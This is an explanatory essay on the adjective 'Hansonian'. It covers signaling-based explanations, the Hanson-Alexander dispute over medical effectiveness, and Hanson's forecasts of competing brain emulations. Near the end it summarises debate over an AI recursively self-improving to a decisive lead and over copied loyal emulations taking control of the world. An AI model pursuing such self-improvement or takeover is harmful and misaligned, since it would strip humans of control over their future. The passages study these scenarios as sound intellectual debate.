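# The adjective "Hansonian": where it came from and how to tell which of its two senses is meant

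## How Robin Hanson's name became an adjective

The adjective "Hansonian" comes from the name of Robin Hanson, an American economist. It has two main senses and is used mostly on economics blogs, on the discussion forum LessWrong and among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

In the Explanation sense, "Hansonian" describes an account that attributes behaviour to hidden motives, which are reasons people act on but do not state and may not be aware of. The usual hidden motive is signaling, which means spending money, time or effort on something because it shows others a quality they cannot observe directly.

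In the Future sense, "Hansonian" describes a future of many competing minds, most of them earning close to a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker going. In the original version, those minds are "ems", Hanson's term for brain emulations, each of which is a particular person's brain scanned and run as software.

### Hanson, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. The biography on his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and a doctorate in social science. Since 1988 he has worked on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. His two books correspond to the two senses of the adjective. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of brain emulations, and *The Elephant in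 the Brain* (2018), written with Kevin Simler, is about hidden motives in everyday life.

Many people who use the word first read Hanson earlier than that, on Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that began in November 2006. Its main contributors were Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The two disagreed about most things concerning AI, and in late 2008 they debated its future at length online. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

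The ideas behind the adjective's futurist sense are older than either site. In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argued that uploaded minds could be copied cheaply, so they would multiply quickly and push wages down, even as total wealth rose.

### Tyler Cowen's portrait of 2007

In the summer of 2007, general readers could find both halves of Hanson's work in *Discover Your Inner Economist*, a popular book by Tyler Cowen, his colleague at George Mason. Cowen (2007) spends several pages on Hanson, calls him a "social revisionist" with "strange ideas," and lists some of them. Hanson pays $200 a year to have his head frozen when he dies. He wants betting markets to settle government policy. He thinks doctors kill as many people as they save. He also expects a "robot economy" that grows by more than 300 percent a year, in which wages may fall below subsistence and leave people without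 capital poor.

Cowen discusses signaling more fully, writing that Hanson comes close to a "single cause" theory of human behaviour, based on evolution. Species have competed for so long that an animal should not waste effort on anything that doesn't help its genes. The crude prediction is that people will either reproduce or try to. But people spend only a few hours a month having sex, so the rest of what they do must serve the same end in other ways, usually by spending effort or resources to show that they are fit mates. They need not intend this. A ninety-year-old woman who knits is not thinking about attracting a man, but she may enjoy knitting because evolution once favoured women who practised their dexterity.

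Cowen does not use the word "Hansonian" in the portrait. He connects signaling with Hanson's ideas about the future only in passing, in a remark about uploaded minds. He presents signaling with an argument but mentions the robot economy only in a list of oddities. He also has wages dropping below subsistence, which differs a little from the later Future sense, where pay settles near the cost of keeping the worker going. For an em, that is mainly the cost of its hardware.

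The exchange that followed did much to make Hanson a recognizable type. In *Colorful Characters*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson remarked that novelists use characters to voice views they are reluctant to state themselves, and that Cowen seemed to have used him in the same way. Cowen answered on his own blog, Marginal Revolution, telling readers to take "at least a sip from the Robin Hanson Kool-Aid". In a 2007 post on EconLog, the blog of the economics site Econlib, another writer admired how Hanson went through Cowen's claims one at a time, and wished that every idea had to pass through "Hanson's razor". That label also comes from his name, but it describes a different habit, holding people to the literal meaning of what they wrote.

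### Dated uses of the word

The adjective was already in use when Cowen's book came out, but with a narrower meaning than either main sense. Hanson had been arguing that extra medicine does little for health. The economist Arnold Kling (2006), in *Crisis of Abundance*, summarised his position as being that health services are a way of showing the sick that we care, and that at the margin harmful care roughly cancels out helpful care. In October 2006 Kling published on Econlib a long email from Hanson setting out the evidence, mainly regressions of health on medical spending that repeatedly found no effect and a large experiment by the research institute RAND with similar results. Kling disagreed, because he thought the average benefit was positive, though small relative to the cost. He referred to these views as Hanson's claims and never called them Hansonian.

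The word appears seven months later. The chronology below lists passages that contain "Hansonian" and have a known date and place, though a few of the dates are approximate.

- May 2007, EconLog. A blogger on Econlib (2007) asks "What is this Hansonian view of medicine" and sends readers to Hanson for the answer. This is the earliest use found. It is unlikely to be the first, because the blogger goes on to call it a view "that you hear me talk about". The word here names a claim about medicine.
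- September 2007, EconLog. Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, takes up the same claim on Econlib (2007) under the title *How Contrarian is the Hansonian View of Medicine?*, since reprinted on Bet On It. Hanson had just proposed halving medical spending, in Cato Unbound's *Cut Medicine in Half* (2007).
- May 2008, a personal blog. A post on medical costs, Nothing Wavering's *What Are We Really Paying For* (2008), mentions a man who watched his elderly father languish in hospital and called the treatment "Hansonian medicine". The adjective has moved from the view to the treatment.
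- September 2013, LessWrong. A commenter uses the word in the Explanation sense.
- February 2015, EconLog. Caplan (2015), in *The Hansonian moralist*, applies it to Hanson himself, as a moral thinker. This fits neither main sense.
- May 2016, Slate Star Codex. The blogger Scott Alexander reviews *The Age of Em* in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* and decides that Hanson's greatest aptitude is for "being really, really Hansonian". The word covers a whole manner of thinking and writing.
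- June 2016, EconLog. Caplan, arguing with Hanson about the same book on Econlib, complains that readers have to "pre-understand Hansonian thought in great detail". The meaning is again the broad one.
- November 2017, EconLog. On Econlib (2017) Caplan introduces a passage in which Hanson defends signaling explanations, and to which Caplan objects, as "the Hansonian heart of the matter"; the post is also available as Bet On It's *Consciousness is All-Important*. Explanation sense.
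- About January 2018, LessWrong. A reviewer of *The Elephant in the Brain* calls the book "a sort of Hansonian sequence", a "sequence" being LessWrong's word for a connected series of posts. Explanation sense.
- April 2023, the blog Transhuman Axiology. A writer called Roko publishes "The Optimistic Hansonian Singularity", which Hanson files under AI risk in his own list of coverage, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*. Future sense, to judge by the title.
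- About 2025, LessWrong. A commenter on *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* sees two plausible long-run outcomes, one of them "Hansonian zero-slack Malthusian competition" and the other a permanent lock-in. Future sense.

These eleven uses are a small, skewed sample. Five come from EconLog, and Caplan wrote at least four of those. The gap between 2008 and 2013 probably reflects which old comment threads still turn up in searches. So neither sense can be dated reliably, and the Future sense in particular may well be older than its first appearance here.

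The medical use is hard to classify. Kling's summary includes a hidden motive (we want to show that we care), which would make "the Hansonian view of medicine" an early case of the Explanation sense. But the May 2007 blog post omits the motive and reports a trial from the late 1970s, in which thousands of people randomly given free medicine consumed 30 to 40 percent more medical services than others and were not noticeably healthier. Someone who learned the word from that post would have taken it to mean "doubtful that more medicine helps", and the man at his father's bedside used it in about that way.

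Alexander's review shows the opposite tendency, using the word with almost no fixed meaning. He gives an example of a "Hansonian literary device" that requires neither a hidden motive nor a low wage. Hanson first makes a sweeping statement about something that sounds impossible to measure, such as that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute. He then gives a curt reference, which fully supports the statement when checked. Finally, he works through every corollary, in this case how long an em's tasks and breaks should last.

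A blogger at Bayesian Investor also uses the word to describe a method. In a post written some time after *The Age of Em* came out, the blogger promises "a non-Hansonian" analysis of whether anyone would create child ems. The whole post is about ems, so the adjective cannot refer to its subject. It seems to refer to Hanson's preference for the "outside view", which means forecasting from how broadly similar cases have gone. The blogger suspects that Hanson wrote little about children in *The Age of Em* because the outside view gives no clear prediction about them.

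### Why this name became a label

Alexander writes that some people are "destined to become adjectives". A reader can recognise an unfamiliar book by David Hume as Humean, and everything Tolkien wrote is Tolkienesque, because a consistent ethos runs through their varied work even when it is hard to define. In Alexander's view, Hanson is more like himself than anybody else he knows. A writer on Econlib (2008) had noticed something similar well before the review, in May 2008, and described a podcast as "typical Robin Hanson" because he moved to the next idea before anyone could absorb the last.

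Alexander describes what it is like to meet these ideas by quoting a remark of Caplan's that Cowen had printed in the 2007 portrait. When a typical economist describes new research, Caplan thinks "Eh, maybe" and forgets about it, but when Hanson does, he thinks "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years. Alexander says he first had the "No way! Impossible!" reaction around 2008, after reading Overcoming Bias.

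This account explains why people can recognise a Hanson argument, but it explains less well why they would attach his name to arguments in general, given that he shared much of the material with others. An August post on Econlib (2007) pairs Caplan with Hanson as economists who see individuals as acting in their own interest or, where they appear irrational, as signaling. On medicine, Caplan insisted that Hanson's beliefs were mainstream, and quoted the Harvard economist David Cutler, who had written that the potential savings were as high as Hanson guessed. Caplan thought Hanson was unique in taking these beliefs to matter for health policy. If Caplan was right, the name marked a willingness to follow a finding that experts already accepted to unwelcome conclusions, rather than ownership of the idea.

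Two further explanations seem plausible, though both are inferences from the uses above and none of the writers argues for them.

One explanation is that the word's users had read the same archive. Alexander lists concepts that recur in Hanson's work, such as signaling, the inside and outside views, and the contrast between farmers and foragers, and recalls that "most of us" learned them piece by piece over years of Overcoming Bias posts. A single adjective can remind such readers of dozens of posts. Caplan described the same situation from the outside when he complained about having to "pre-understand" Hansonian thought, and a commenter under his post agreed, saying he often found Hanson's Facebook posts very difficult to unpack. The shared archive explains the word's spread on LessWrong better than its coinage. In May 2007 Overcoming Bias was only six months old, and the EconLog blogger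 plainly did not expect readers to know what the Hansonian view was, since the post opens by asking.

The other explanation is that ordinary English has no word for the whole style. "Cynical" comes closest, but it suggests that people know their real motives, which Cowen's knitting grandmother does not. "Evolutionary" leaves out the economics. "Signaling" names only one motive, and readers disagree about whether it is the centre of Hanson's thought. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Controlling for a thinker's big idea* was surprised that the post did not give signaling as Hanson's big idea. The reply was that Hanson has many big ideas and that the previous section had already mentioned signaling.

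This argument is weaker for the Future sense. "Malthusian" already describes competition that drives living standards down, after the economist Malthus, who argued that population grows until people have barely enough to live on. The LessWrong commenter of about 2025 also used that word. "Hansonian" probably adds the idea that the workers are software and can multiply as fast as someone can pay for the hardware.

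## Building and testing a Hansonian explanation

In the Explanation sense, a Hansonian account starts from something people do and the purpose they give for doing it. Building and testing one takes five steps. Take charity:

1. State the official purpose. Donors say they want to help.
2. Look for behaviour that this purpose explains badly. Few donors check how much good a charity does with their money.
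3. Propose a hidden motive that explains it better. Perhaps donors want to look generous.
4. Find a situation in which the two motives would lead to different behaviour. Someone who only wants to help would give as much in secret as in public, and someone who wants to look generous would give less in secret.
5. See what people do in that situation.

Several motives usually fit the same odd behaviour, so finding one that fits is not enough. Only a case where those motives would lead to different behaviour can show which one is at work.

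### "X is not about Y"

Hanson's formula for the result is "X is not about Y", where X is the activity and Y is its stated purpose, as in food isn't about nutrition, school isn't about learning, and medicine isn't about health. He was using the formula by about October 2008, when Caplan told Econlib readers of Hanson's claim that politics isn't about policy and added, "I think he exaggerates".

Simler and Hanson give the full argument in *The Elephant in the Brain*. The first half of the book explains why people would hide motives from themselves. Other people punish obvious self-seeking, so we deny our motives to ourselves, as 80,000 Hours' *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018) puts it, "lest we accidentally reveal them to others". In the second half, Simler and Hanson go through ten areas of life, from body language and laughter to religion and politics, looking for what the official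 purpose doesn't explain.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), Hanson told Cowen that "well over 90 percent" of human behaviour in a rich society traces back to signaling. When Cowen asked about the rest, Hanson suggested scratching your butt as an example.

Read literally, the formula claims more than the argument for it can support. In *Book Review: The Elephant in the Brain*, the LessWrong reviewer who called the book a Hansonian sequence summarizes Hanson's usual reasoning: if people cared only about Y, they would do Z, which achieves Y far better; they don't do Z, so they must care about something else instead. The reviewer objects to the "instead", because the argument shows only that they also care about something else. The book predicts that lavish living rooms would eventually disappear in a world where nobody could notice anyone else's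 possessions, but the reviewer would keep a nice one, having spent a large part of life in it without guests. The book's own wording is often milder than the formula, such as its claim that education "isn't just about learning".

Behaviour can also diverge from its supposed purpose without any hidden motive. A LessWrong writer explained "food isn't about nutrition" by saying that taste evolved as a rough guide to what is nourishing, and food companies now design products to please it, so people eat badly without trying to impress anyone. A commenter had assumed the slogan was about status, since the foods people consider virtuous, such as organic and "artisan" ones, tend to take a lot of resources to produce. Both explanations fit the slogan, so a reader can't tell from the slogan alone which one is meant.

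### When a signal separates people

Signaling, the usual hidden motive, works only under a condition that is easy to write down. Suppose some people are able and others are not, and an audience can't tell which are which. Let R be the reward for being taken as able. A signal separates the two types when

cost to the able < R < cost to the others.

In an invented case, an employer pays 40 extra to anyone with a certificate. The course is dull and difficult, so an able person would take it only for at least 20 in extra pay, and anyone else only for at least 60. The able gain 40 − 20 = 20 by taking it. The others would lose 60 − 40 = 20, so they stay away. Every certificate holder is therefore able, and the employer is right to pay them more, even if the course teaches nothing.

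The separation depends on the size of the reward and the costs. At a reward of 70, both types would take the course, and the employer could no longer learn anything from the certificate. At a reward of 10, neither would. If someone found an easy way to cheat, and the cost to the less able fell from 60 to 30, they would all enrol too, and the employer would have to demand something harder.

The waste in this example is the 20 that able people spend to prove an ability they had before they enrolled. If the employer could observe ability directly, able people could keep the whole 40. Hanson has suggested policies along these lines, such as making income records public so that people have less need to show wealth through what they buy.

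Higher pay for certificate holders can't show whether a course teaches anything, since they would earn more either way. A commenter in a 2013 LessWrong thread on signaling described more revealing behaviour. Someone who already speaks Chinese might still take a Chinese course to get the certificate, while someone who wanted only the language might skip the course and spend afternoons playing mahjong in Chinatown.

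### Medicine as a way to show that you care

Medicine is the case Hanson has worked out most fully. His paper *Showing that you care* (2007) describes patterns that fit badly with the stated purpose of getting well. People are more willing to give their associates medical help than other kinds, and they want others to see them giving it. Additional medical spending improves health little compared with other influences. People also take more interest in public signs of medical quality than in private ones.

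He proposes that the hidden motive dates from a time when people depended on allies but couldn't be sure who would stay loyal. Anyone who helped in a health crisis was probably a reliable ally. In his account, we inherited the habit of treating care as proof of concern, so we want to spend enough to distinguish ourselves from "posers" who care less. The separating condition applies here too, but the trait being signaled is loyalty rather than ability.

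Hanson sees the same motive in the doctors who treated the dying King Charles. They made him swallow a toxic metal, prodded him with a red-hot poker and attached pigeon droppings to his feet. According to 80,000 Hours, Hanson suspects that the doctors, whatever they believed about the treatments, also needed the king and the public to see how much they cared.

Hanson relies mainly on the RAND Health Insurance Experiment for his claim that extra care does little. In the 1970s researchers randomly assigned about 7,700 people to insurance plans for three to five years. The plans ranged from free care to coverage that paid for very little until a family had spent $1,000. Random assignment matters because sick people spend more on medicine, so simply comparing the health of high and low spenders can mislead. In this trial, which the EconLog post of May 2007 described, people with cheaper care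 used more of it and, on Hanson's reading, ended up no healthier.

Blood pressure, one of about thirty health measures, did improve by enough to pass the usual 5 percent test for statistical significance. Hanson discounts this result, since thirty measures with no real effect would produce one or two like it by luck. Alexander thinks the improvement was real. He points to a follow-up paper in which the effect was about three times as large among people who started with high blood pressure. In that group, those with good insurance were 20 percentage points more likely to be treated for it. A chance result would not usually be larger among the patients doctors would treat.

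Whichever of them is right about blood pressure, the experiment tested marginal care, the care that people on one plan got and people on another did not, so it can't show what would happen if everyone stopped seeing doctors. Hanson has had some expert support on marginal care. In *Half Right* (Cato Unbound, 2007), David Cutler responded to Hanson's proposal to halve medical spending and agreed that much of that spending "doesn't add much value".

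### The 2024 exchange with Scott Alexander

In April 2024 Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote that Hanson "more or less believes medicine doesn't work". He thought that belief was plainly false. The share of heart attack patients who died within thirty days fell from 20 percent in 1995 to 12.4 percent in 2015. Cancer survival had also risen, and he argued that earlier diagnosis explained only part of the rise.

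In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson denied thinking that all medicine is useless. If he did, he argued, he would have proposed cutting all of it, not half. He and Simler had written that medicine today is "often very effective", and had asked only whether spending $7,000 a year on it improves health more than spending $5,000. He claimed that the health effect of marginal medicine is typically small, though not zero, and worth little relative to its cost. Treatments for cancer and heart attacks might be exceptions.

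Alexander's better argument was that insurance experiments can fail to detect the benefits of treatments that work. For insurance to improve health, people must see doctors more, doctors must diagnose more, patients must get more treatment, and the treatment must work. Each step dilutes the effect. His example was Oregon, which in 2008 used a lottery to allocate places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans. About 17.5 percent of the insured group took diabetes drugs, against 12.5 percent of the others. The drugs lower a standard blood-sugar measure by about one point in people who take them, so a difference of 5 percentage points in use should lower the group average by about 0.05 points. The researchers' margin of error was 0.1 points either way, so they could not have distinguished drugs that work as advertised from drugs that do nothing.

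In *Response to Hanson On Health Care* (2024), Alexander compared this to testing whether guns kill by giving a thousand people vouchers for guns and then counting murder convictions. If the vouchers lead only three more people to shoot someone, the extra deaths will look like noise, even if every shooting is fatal.

Hanson answered by citing a trial in the Indian state of Karnataka with some 52,000 people, half of whom got free or cheap access to hospital insurance. At eighteen months, 13.5 percent a year were using insurance in the free group and 7.7 percent in the control group, and the researchers could rule out average health gains above about a tenth of a standard deviation. Alexander replied that the increase in use showed up only after the researchers counted spillovers from neighbours who also had insurance. The trial also doesn't constrain the value of treatment very much. If all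 the benefit went to the few extra people who used the insurance, each of them could have gained more than a full standard deviation without the average gain exceeding a tenth.

Alexander's evidence included a much larger experiment, in which the US tax authority sent letters about the penalty for being uninsured to 3.9 million households chosen at random from 4.5 million. Over the next two years, there was about one fewer death for every 1,648 people aged 45 to 64 in the households that got letters. Hanson noticed that the result was much weaker for the other age ranges the researchers had tried. Jacob Goldin, who co-wrote the study, replied in an email that Alexander printed in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*. Goldin said that his team had picked the age range where an effect would be easiest to detect, and that the gap in deaths had widened over time, as one would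 expect from a real effect. He also thought the study was good evidence that insurance saves lives but weak evidence of how many.

Alexander also argued that if nobody can tell good treatments from bad, nobody can cut only the bad ones, and if people can tell, Hanson's view sounds like what most doctors already believe. As an example, Alexander asked whether he should skip a $300 helmet that specialists had recommended for his baby son's misshapen head.

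In *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, Hanson said that people can tell, at least roughly, which treatments to cut. A patient can look up how well a treatment rates in Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of trials, or find out whether small hospitals and low-spending regions provide it. The patient can also ask how strongly the doctor recommends it, and whether it would be worth buying without insurance. Hanson thought these checks would identify far more to cut than the medical consensus does. On 10 May Alexander wrote that he basically agreed and apologised for being suspicious, though he still disagreed about the insurance studies.

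The question about buying without insurance may be the weakest of these. Goldin also pointed to a study of 65-year-olds whose drug costs jumped once they passed a budget that depended on their month of birth. Those with smaller budgets took fewer drugs and died more often. The patients at highest risk of a heart attack cut back the most on the drugs most likely to prevent one. Alexander expected Hanson to answer that stopping a drug is different from never starting it. Still, if patients are this bad at judging what to give up, they won't reliably drop the least useful care when prices rise.

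A moderate claim survives the exchange: a good deal of extra care in rich countries improves health less than people expect. Whether it has almost no effect is still in dispute. The narrow use of the adjective has survived too, since *Medical Roundup #3* later summarised the exchange under a heading about Hansonian medicine.

### Why useless care would not prove signaling

Even if Hanson is right that extra care adds little health, it doesn't follow that people buy it to signal. Alexander believes that lots of medicine is useless but explains it without signaling. Doctors order too many tests, and they prescribe antibiotics for viral illnesses to please patients. Patients don't know which treatments work. Some care also does good that the insurance studies would miss. When a commenter described the pain of an ear infection, Alexander pointed out that sparing someone a day of agony would not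 have counted as a benefit in any of those studies.

The RAND result has an even more ordinary explanation. People used more medicine when it was free, as they would with almost anything. Someone who pays nothing for a visit will go even if it is worth very little to them, whether or not anyone else knows about it.

To support signaling in particular, Hanson needs a case where people seeking health and people showing concern would act differently, and his theory supplies one. He said on Conversations with Tyler that people who push medicine on their relatives don't much care what works, because neither the relatives nor the onlookers know. If those audiences knew more, the people pushing medicine would care more. A researcher could test this by telling some families privately which local hospital had the better survival rate, and telling other families in a way that all their friends would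 hear about. People who wanted health would use the information in both cases, while people who wanted to show concern would use it mainly when their friends knew.

Hanson's paper says that people care more about public than private signs of quality, as his theory requires. But he built the theory partly to explain this pattern, so the pattern can't also serve as an independent test. A new experiment would be stronger evidence.

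The paper's referees had other doubts, some of which Hanson printed in a blog post also called *Showing That You Care*. One wondered why taxpayers would pay to impress a sick stranger they will never meet. Another suggested that people support medical care for others because they hope for a cure in case they, or someone close to them, catch the same disease. A commenter on the post suggested that people might want to look caring to everyone else rather than to the patient. That helps explain why taxpayers would pay for a stranger's care, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any support for medicine would fit it.

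### Explanations that fit every outcome

In the same 2013 LessWrong thread, a commenter illustrated an extreme form of this problem with the "Hansonian fundamentalist", "an imaginary figure that appears in my head", and warned readers not to confuse him with Hanson. The fundamentalist thinks people want nothing but status. If someone learns Chinese for a job that requires it, he explains real fluency as a signal that is hard to fake, but he also calls it signaling if the person bluffs through the training and relies on a bilingual secretary. His theory fits whatever the person does, so no behavior can count as evidence against it.

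Another participant had complained that if every act is signaling, calling something signaling is as uninformative as calling lunch "material". The reply was that a claim about everything can still be informative, as "all matter is made of atoms" is. That is fair, but chemists who believed in atoms made predictions that could have failed. The claim that all behaviour is signaling needs such predictions too, like the one about private information on hospitals.

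A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a more specific version of the worry. Another participant had written that people avoid thinking explicitly about status because it looks better to do things for their own sake. The commenter objected that this came close to a trick, since anyone arguing this way could cite talk about status as evidence that status matters, and could also cite silence as evidence by calling it self-deception.

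Whether the objection succeeds depends on how often people without the motive would deny it. If nine in ten people deny caring about status whether or not they do, a denial is not evidence either way. It would be evidence of the motive only if status-seekers denied it more often than other people. The participant conceded that the worry was reasonable and relied on behaviour instead, such as communities drifting into extreme beliefs without any apparent argument for them. The commenter thought status played only a small part in that, and pointed to research on radicalisation. For example, moderates often leave a group, which makes the remaining members more extreme on average. The two sides can at least check this, because if departures explain the drift, members who stay should keep roughly the views they had before.

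### Whether it matters what people intend

Many people reject signaling explanations because they don't feel themselves signaling. In *Authentic Signals*, a November 2017 post, Hanson compared signaling to eating. We say people eat because they need nutrition, and nobody objects that they really eat because they are hungry. Hunger is the immediate cause, and the need for food explains why we get hungry. In the same way, people may sincerely enjoy giving opinions on everything because having opinions that others want to hear is associated with high status. Hanson suspected that people object only in the case of signaling because they hear an accusation of showing off on purpose and lying about it, both of which are mildly shameful.

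A commenter on the post spotted a gap in the comparison. Nutrition is the function of eating, but it isn't usually anyone's motive, and Hanson's book is about motives. An evolutionary account of a habit's function can be true even if nobody now pursues that goal, consciously or otherwise. So anyone who claims a hidden motive has to show more than a useful function. They should be able to show that people change their behavior when it can no longer achieve the hidden goal, as when donors give less in secret.

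Caplan thought intentions mattered for another reason. In a reply on Econlib, he argued that signaling is wasteful only because people dislike sending the signal. If students loved every hour of school, it would hardly matter that they were only proving how clever they were. He also rejected the comparison with food, arguing that desire is often the real reason people eat or have sex. Many people, he said, choose flavour over nutrition, and most people who have sex take care not to reproduce.

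Caplan allowed that people who enjoy signaling might still do too much of it. When Cowen later put a similar point to Hanson, in 2018, Hanson answered that the harm lies in what signalers do to one another. Young men might enjoy proving their strength in battle every day until they die at 25, but society would still lose a great deal. Enjoyment therefore reduces the waste but does not always remove it, and any estimate of the waste has to include the harm to other people.

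The economist David Friedman raised a different difficulty in a comment under Caplan's post. If people enjoy sending a signal whether or not it is true, nobody can trust it. In the certificate example, suppose everyone would pay 5 to attend the course because they liked it. Both types would enrol even with no reward, and the employer would learn nothing from the certificate. Friedman's solution was a signal that costs more when it is false and costs little, or is even pleasant, when it is true. If the able would pay 5 to take the course and it still cost everyone else 60, the employer could still trust the certificate, and the able would no longer waste effort getting it.

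## Working out a Hansonian future

A Hansonian future, in the Future sense, needs minds that someone can copy cheaply and many owners competing to put them to work. It also needs there to be no singleton, a single decision-making power able to prevent or settle competition everywhere. The rest is mostly arithmetic about pay:

1. While a job pays more than a copy costs to run, some owner can profit by making another copy.
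2. Each new copy competes with the existing workers, so pay falls.
3. Copying stops when pay has fallen to the running cost, which for these workers is a subsistence wage.

Suppose employers spend 60 million dollars a year on one kind of job, and 1,000 people do it for 60,000 each. Someone then makes a software worker that does the job equally well and costs 2,000 a year to run. The first copy brings its owner a profit of nearly 58,000 a year, so more follow. By the time there are 3,000 workers, pay has dropped to 20,000, and people who can't live on that have to leave. Copying continues until 30,000 workers earn 2,000 each, at which point one more copy would lose money.

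The fixed total of 60 million is a simplification, because employers may spend more on labour overall when it gets cheaper. Suppose instead that pay halves only when the number of workers quadruples. Pay then reaches 2,000 at 900,000 workers, and employers spend 1.8 billion on them. There are many more workers than under the fixed total, but pay still falls to the running cost.

The assumption about competition matters more. A single owner of all the copies would make 58 million a year by running 1,000 of them and nothing by running 30,000, so it would keep them scarce. Rivals would find it hard to do the same, since any owner who ran fewer copies would leave the profit to the others. It doesn't take many rivals to bring pay down. With total spending fixed at 60 million, pay in Cournot's model, a standard one for a few sellers who each decide how much to supply, is 4,000 with two owners and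 about 2,070 with thirty.

Cheap copying also speeds up growth. A modern economy can build machines quickly, but a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, and each extra machine adds less without people to run it. If factories could make workers as fast as machines, both could double together, and the economy could grow about as fast as its factories could reproduce themselves.

### What *The Age of Em* predicts

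Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applies this reasoning to brain emulations. He assumes that ems are cheap to make, then uses standard physics, economics and other sciences to predict what a world with them would be like. Where he needs further assumptions, he picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes the analysis easier. For example, he usually assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. The low wages in his scenario depend on this assumption of low regulation.

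His wage prediction is a little looser than the invented example. Once ems of 1,000 different people compete for jobs, and there are 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If running an em costs 2,000, wages could be up to about 8,000. The number of different people presumably matters because the copies of one irreplaceable expert could agree to limit their number.

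Most ems in this world are copies that end after a short task. Most wages go to copies of the 1,000 or so most productive people. Ems work perhaps twelve hours a day, but they needn't suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and they spend their leisure in comfortable virtual surroundings.

An em's running cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so an em can live more cheaply by running slower. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander worked out how an em with $10 in savings could retire. If a year at normal speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, which is what $10 earns in a year at 1 percent interest. The em could live on the interest indefinitely, though it would experience only about a week every twenty years.

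Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. He bases this partly on how long present-day factories take to make as many machines as they contain, which he puts at one to three months, and partly on history. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter by Hanson, says that early humans doubled in number every 250,000 years and farmers every thousand, and that the industrial economy doubles every fifteen years. The shift to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the shift to industry made it about 67 times faster again. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks, though Hanson's own figure in the chapter is two weeks. But two earlier jumps are very little to extrapolate from. The factory estimate also counts only the machines inside factories, not the mines and power stations that supply them.

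Biological humans can't earn wages in this world, but they can own things. Hanson expects their share of all wealth to shrink while their total wealth rises fast. He compares them to today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob. He advises people who want to survive in an em world to diversify their assets away from wages. Someone with no assets would have to rely on other people's generosity.

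Hanson doesn't claim much certainty for his analysis. In a passage that Alexander quotes on Slate Star Codex, he expects it to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent unconditionally. Alexander found even that hard to reconcile with a book that spends two pages on how ems will swear. He also checked a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, one of Hanson's examples of successful forecasting, and judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

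### The same idea without ems

In the 2008 chapter, Hanson looks a million years ahead, to a time when our descendants are spreading between the stars. His argument doesn't involve ems. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has it. Useful resources lie at "oases", such as stars, with near-empty space between them. Colonists send a "seed" to an oasis, use up what is there to build more seeds, and send those on to other oases.

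Colonists who spend resources on luxuries move a little more slowly, and the difference adds up over such distances. A group that advances 1 percent more slowly than another is 1,000 light years behind by the time the leaders have gone 100,000. Those who live better fall behind, so the front of the wave fills with colonists who spend almost nothing on anything except moving forward. Wages play no part in this. Hanson calls these colonists' lives "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries.

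Hanson put at least a 5 percent chance on his assumptions fitting at least 5 percent of our descendants. One is a lack of coordination. A strong government could impose one way of life on all the colonists, but only if it acted early. Once enough fast colonists of different kinds have left, threats and rewards from home can't reach them.

Competition is also much weaker far behind the frontier, so even in Hanson's own model it doesn't remove luxuries everywhere. Sending an invasion between stars takes more resources than the invader could gain, so the first settlers at an oasis can hold it indefinitely. If a few of them stay behind, Hanson thinks they could have more or less arbitrary habits, which would shape the region for a long time.

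### Could one project pull ahead?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republishes their 2008 debate, which was mainly about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. If it could, it might become a singleton, which would end the competition.

In the case of brain emulations, Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build them once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He thought the leader would be hardly more than a year ahead, because information leaks and success attracts investment in rivals. Some people would get far richer than others, but growth would spread through the whole economy, as it did after the Industrial Revolution.

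Yudkowsky expected a sudden local takeover. An AI that is good enough at designing AI can improve itself, and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. He thought this could put one system far ahead of everyone else before they could respond. Hanson objected that going from unimportant to world-dominating within a week would take about sixty doublings of capability, far more than AI researchers or growth economists would predict. Yudkowsky answered that his argument didn't depend on this happening within a week. The AI might take years to reach the critical point, and a two-year burst of improvement would still be fast enough.

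Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, raised a problem that didn't require self-improving AI. A government could scan a few capable and loyal people and copy them by the million, so that all the copies started with the same aims. It could then test their loyalty and replace any that drifted with a saved earlier version. Such a group could cooperate better than any cartel in history and might take control of the world.

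Hanson replied that profit-seeking projects would choose people for their earning power, and that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project to a private firm. This is a serious difficulty for the Future sense, because cheap copying lowers wages when rivals own the copies, but it could also help one rival win outright.

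### From ems to competing AIs

Pay falls in the invented example whether the software worker is an em or an ordinary computer program. Hanson recognised this during the debate, noting in a post in Hanson and Yudkowsky that AIs, like ems, could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds, and that economists' models usually don't distinguish between AI and human agents.

Most of the detail in *The Age of Em* depends on emulation, though. Hanson can predict how ems will love, worship and tell stories because they have human minds that nobody understands well enough to redesign. Developers can change an AI much more freely. He also expected ems to arrive before other AI was halfway to human level.

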